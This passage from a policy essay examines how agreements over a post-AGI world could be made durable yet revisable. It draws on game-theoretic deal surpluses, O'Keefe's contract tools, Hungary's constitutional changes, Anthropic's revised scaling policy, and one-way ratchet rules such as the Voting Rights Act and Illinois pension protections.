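Permanent terms also make a seizure of power easier to recognise. A government can take back votes at a scheduled review without breaking its word, but if the treaty has no review, taking them back breaks the treaty and gives courts, allies and the government's own officials a clear reason to object.

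### Deals that are possible only early

A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house. Forethought argues that some agreements about the world after an intelligence explosion work the same way. As long as the United States and China have even odds of dominating, both would rather have a guaranteed share than gamble. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, so they would have to make the deal before then.

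Waiting is costly even when one side is already ahead. If both governments expected the leader's 80% chance of winning to rise, they would already put it above 80%. Suppose, then, that next year it will be either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. Forethought measures the value of a deal by its surplus, the units left over once each side has received the amount it values as much as the gamble. In the earlier example, with 10,000 units at stake, the figures are:

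| Stronger side's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Weaker side's share under Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9,353 | 3,120 |
| 80% | 8,409 | 2,150 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 1,150 |

If the two sides wait, the average surplus falls from 8,409 to 7,685, because a move towards certainty reduces it by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. The weaker side's average share falls only from 2,150 to 2,130, but waiting turns that share into a coin toss between 3,120 and 1,150. With the example's logarithmic utility, the coin toss is worth only as much as a guaranteed 1,900. The stronger side also loses by waiting, but by fewer than 50 units measured the same way, so it has less reason to settle quickly.

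Forethought divides the surplus differently and finds that the stronger side may gain by waiting. The weaker side can then offer the stronger side a slightly larger share to sign now, which leaves both better off than if they waited.

The argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds. A government that privately expects to catch up will prefer to wait, and two overconfident governments may both wait. Forethought also says that voluntary deals of this kind hurt nobody else, which is doubtful when two powers divide resources that neither yet owns. The Netherlands or Brazil could be left with nothing to bargain over. Smaller states therefore have a strong reason to get their share written into the early deal.

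An early deal also does little good if the winner ignores it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements. An early deal would therefore still need enforcement devices, such as shared chip keys or assets in escrow, and the parties would have to set these up before the balance of power shifted.

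### Deciding before people are ready

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. A homeowner may regret buying fire insurance they never needed, but the purchase was still sensible. Someone who sells a claim on future wealth because they cannot imagine a use for it may later realise that their reasoning was poor from the start. The law stops children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts for a similar reason. The mistake would also be harder to repair after AGI, because people might no longer be able to earn the money back by working.

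One safeguard would be to let people sign only if they could show they understood what they were giving up. Forethought admits that it would be hard to decide how much understanding to require, citing disputes over consent to euthanasia and organ donation.

Another option, proposed by Forethought, would be to void a deal if a party had seriously misjudged it, given what anyone could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. The parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether to void the deal.

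These safeguards suit private deals better than treaties. Between states, a voiding rule amounts to a revision right, and the stronger party may have built the model used as judge. The rule would be safer if only the weaker side could invoke it.

Forethought's cap on what people can stake, perhaps 10% of their eventual claim, transfers better. Suppose two powers with even odds agree to split a tenth of the 10,000 units equally, and whoever wins takes the rest. The winner ends up with 9,500 units and the loser with 500, instead of the 1 it would get without a deal. Beforehand, each side would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an equal split of everything. The small deal therefore provides much of the insurance that a full split would provide.

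The winner also has less reason to break the partial deal, since doing so would add only 500 units to the 9,500 it already had, while breaking the full deal would double its holdings. The drawback is that the winner alone would decide what happens to the other nine-tenths, instead of the question staying open for wiser people.

### Leaving decisions for later, within limits

In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), O'Keefe looked for a way to settle some terms now without guessing the rest. He separated three problems drafters face. They may know the possible outcomes but not which will happen, as with a coin toss. They may not know what the possible outcomes are, as with a die that has an unknown number of sides. Or they may know the outcome and still find it unfamiliar, like a traveller going to a country they have never visited.

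Drafters can write a clause for each possible outcome only if they know what the outcomes are. When they don't, O'Keefe proposes that the parties agree now to be bound by decisions that someone will make after advanced AI arrives, and that they limit those decisions in advance.

The simplest device is an option. In one example, a landowner offers a plot for $5,000 and accepts $100 for a promise not to withdraw the offer for 30 days. The buyer can use that time to learn more while the price stays fixed. The founders of an AI project could hold an option to buy another 10% of it at the value agreed at signing. Even if the project became 32 times as valuable, the price would stay the same, and the founders would not need the United States to agree to new terms.

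Parties can also agree on a standard and leave a judge to apply it. American courts enforce a vague standard if they can find something to measure it against. A federal appeals court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because the publishing industry had recognised practices. In 1981, a court refused to enforce an author and a publisher's promise to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because nothing showed how much effort was enough.

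A bare duty to renegotiate has the same weakness. Intelsat's clause partly avoided it by listing what the permanent arrangements had to contain. A 1994 model contract for oil exploration in Qatar used a broader standard. If new laws hurt the contractor's finances, the two sides had to negotiate a solution that restored the contract's original economic balance.

If talks fail, a third party can decide. O'Keefe describes experts who settle technical or valuation disputes, boards of neutral specialists who follow a construction project from the start, and arbitrators. He advises against naming an individual expert years ahead, since that person may have died or acquired a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arises. Courts in most countries will enforce a foreign arbitrator's award against a company, but none of them could enforce one against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

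O'Keefe recognised that renegotiation can go badly when one side's alternatives improve after signing. He suggested default rules that restore the original balance, for example by making the advantaged side pay heavily if talks fail.

When he announced the study online, a reader raised a deeper objection. If AGI quickly makes one group dominant, the others will want to be confident that that group will keep its earlier promises to share resources and not harm people. Making those promises easier to change could leave everyone else worse off.

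O'Keefe replied that his tools settle what a contract requires in circumstances its drafters could not foresee, and do not change the contract itself. But he accepted that a powerful party might exploit this flexibility, and that in some cases the danger would outweigh the benefits. He thought flexibility was justified when a rigid term rested on an assumption that AI would probably overturn and the procedure for filling in the details was strong enough.

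That reply does not answer the reader's point for the most powerful states, because no procedure is strong enough if one party can ignore the judge. It also suggests a way to decide which terms of an AI agreement to fix now. Negotiators can fix a guaranteed percentage of the project's output now because they don't need a forecast to do so. But a guaranteed number of chips could be worthless in five years, so for computing power they need a standard such as "enough computing power to run the current model".

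### How Hungary's government rewrote its own limits

Strong parties have often used revision procedures to get stronger. In a 2013 article, the legal scholar David Landau used the term "abusive constitutionalism" for amending or replacing a constitution to make a country less democratic. Leaders who do this can usually point to a legal procedure, which makes them harder to oppose than coup organisers.

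Hungary was one of his main cases. Negotiators rewrote its constitution in 1989 as communist rule ended, and under its preamble the rewritten text would apply until the country adopted a new constitution. Two-thirds of the members of parliament could amend this interim text, but a rule added in 1995 required four-fifths to approve the procedure for drafting a replacement.

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. They used their two-thirds majority to repeal the four-fifths rule. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments, parliament took away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution by 262 votes to 44, about five weeks after receiving the bill. Most opposition members boycotted the process.

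Parliament also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and let the governing majority choose new judges without the opposition's agreement. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. In 2014, Fidesz again won two-thirds of the seats, this time with 45% of the vote, under election rules it had rewritten.

Fidesz had clearly won the election, and the old constitution did invite a replacement. But the drafters of the four-fifths rule had left it open to repeal by a two-thirds vote, so it failed as soon as one party held that many seats. The founders' veto in the summary of MacAskill's plan would have the same flaw if it did not cover its own repeal.

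A limit can hold if an independent body enforces it. Colombia's president, Álvaro Uribe, won a second term after an amendment allowed him to run again, and his supporters then sought a referendum that would permit a third. The Constitutional Court blocked it in February 2010, partly because a third term would upset the balance of powers so badly that it would amount to replacing the constitution. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office.

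### Promises that a company can change alone

Hungary's opposition at least had seats in parliament, whereas the public usually has no vote on changing the safety commitments an AI company makes to it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

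Anthropic can change the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

The company's main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also pointed to slow government action and to security standards that no company could meet alone.

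Another reason was that the policy's triggers were hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these results did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available.

The old policy also left Anthropic to judge whether its models had crossed a threshold. The company had a reason not to declare a crossing, because doing so could force a pause. OpenAI's right to declare AGI had a similar problem, though in that case Microsoft stood to lose from the declaration.

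Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change, which he led. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that rigid promises can bind a company to actions that turn out to be bad for safety. He says he would have wanted a far less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat it as fixed. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund add that a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause for cases where competitors did not match the policy's safeguards.

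One critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had described the policy as binding. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

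Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, because existing safeguards stayed in place and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the company's new regular risk reports. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding risk reports, and that Anthropic still mostly evaluates itself.

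One of Anthropic's published goals, set in February, was to match the outside testers in its bug bounty programme at finding ways around its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic judged in October that it had succeeded, almost three months early. It may well be right, but the company set the goal, chose the comparison and announced the result itself.

The new policy does contain conditional promises to delay. Anthropic would hold back a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors had strong safety measures that it did not yet match. It would decide for itself whether either condition had been met.

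Anthropic delayed a model even after dropping its pause commitment. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its latest model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes it as a delay to training. The public benefited from the decision but had no right to it, and could not have objected if the company had gone ahead.

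Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Under such a law, no single company could revise the terms. The law would also address Anthropic's argument about competition, because it would bind Anthropic's American rivals too, though not developers abroad. Permanent terms make more sense in a mutual agreement than in one competitor's promise, which the others can exploit.

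### A floor that can only rise

Negotiators could take a middle course by fixing a floor and allowing only changes that improve the beneficiaries' position. NAFTA, for example, let governments keep certain existing laws that broke its investment rules, and amend them only in ways that did not make them less compliant. Anthropic similarly promises in its policy to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons "equally or more robust".

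Someone has to decide whether a change is an improvement, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave that decision to outsiders. States with a record of excluding Black voters, including Louisiana, had to get approval from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington before changing any voting rule. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the test was whether a change would leave minority voters worse off. The state had to prove that it would not, and the old rule stayed in force until it had done so. Delay therefore favoured minority voters whenever the old rule was better for them.

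The 1976 case also showed that a rule against making things worse protects a group very little if the group starts from a weak position. Black residents made up about 45% of New Orleans but had won no seats on the city council in the 1960s. A new plan would probably give them one or two of the seven seats, and the court allowed it because that was better than none.

Even people on the same side can disagree about what counts as an improvement. In 2001 Georgia redrew its state senate districts, leaving Black voters with smaller majorities in some safe seats and more influence elsewhere. Most of the state's Black senators voted for the plan, but the Justice Department opposed it. In 2003 the Supreme Court sided with Georgia's approach by five votes to four. Congress rejected the Court's reading three years later.

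The system effectively ended in 2013, when the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which states needed approval. The rule against leaving voters worse off survived, but without the formula, states no longer had to seek approval under it. An AI treaty with a similar rule would need to protect the list of who must seek approval, and the body that grants it, as firmly as the rule itself.

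The eight smaller founders are the natural judges of their own case. Requiring six of them to agree before their share can be lowered would avoid an argument over definitions. But the United States could still win them over one at a time, perhaps with payments that looked generous to a government facing an election.

A floor can also protect its beneficiaries at the expense of people who come later. The Illinois constitution of 1970 forbids cuts to public employees' pension benefits but lets legislators raise them. In 1989 legislators gave retired workers a 3% compound annual increase, regardless of inflation. When the pension funds were about $100 billion short, legislators tried to reduce the increase, but the state's Supreme Court unanimously struck down the cut in 2015. The state could still reduce benefits for future employees, and those hired since 2011 receive much smaller pensions.

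Permanent shares in an AI project could do the same to countries that join late and to people not yet born. Later generations might also want to give up a protection for something they value more, such as giving up votes for a share of the income, and a floor that can only rise would stop them.

A slow procedure for lowering a guaranteed share would let the parties change it later without letting the stronger party force a quick cut. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. The founders of an AI project could adopt a similar rule and allow a cut in their guaranteed share only if six of the eight approved it twice, ten years apart. No government could then take that share away in a single round of talks at the height of an intelligence explosion. But if the guarantee turned out to be a mistake, the founders would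 have to live with it for ten years.
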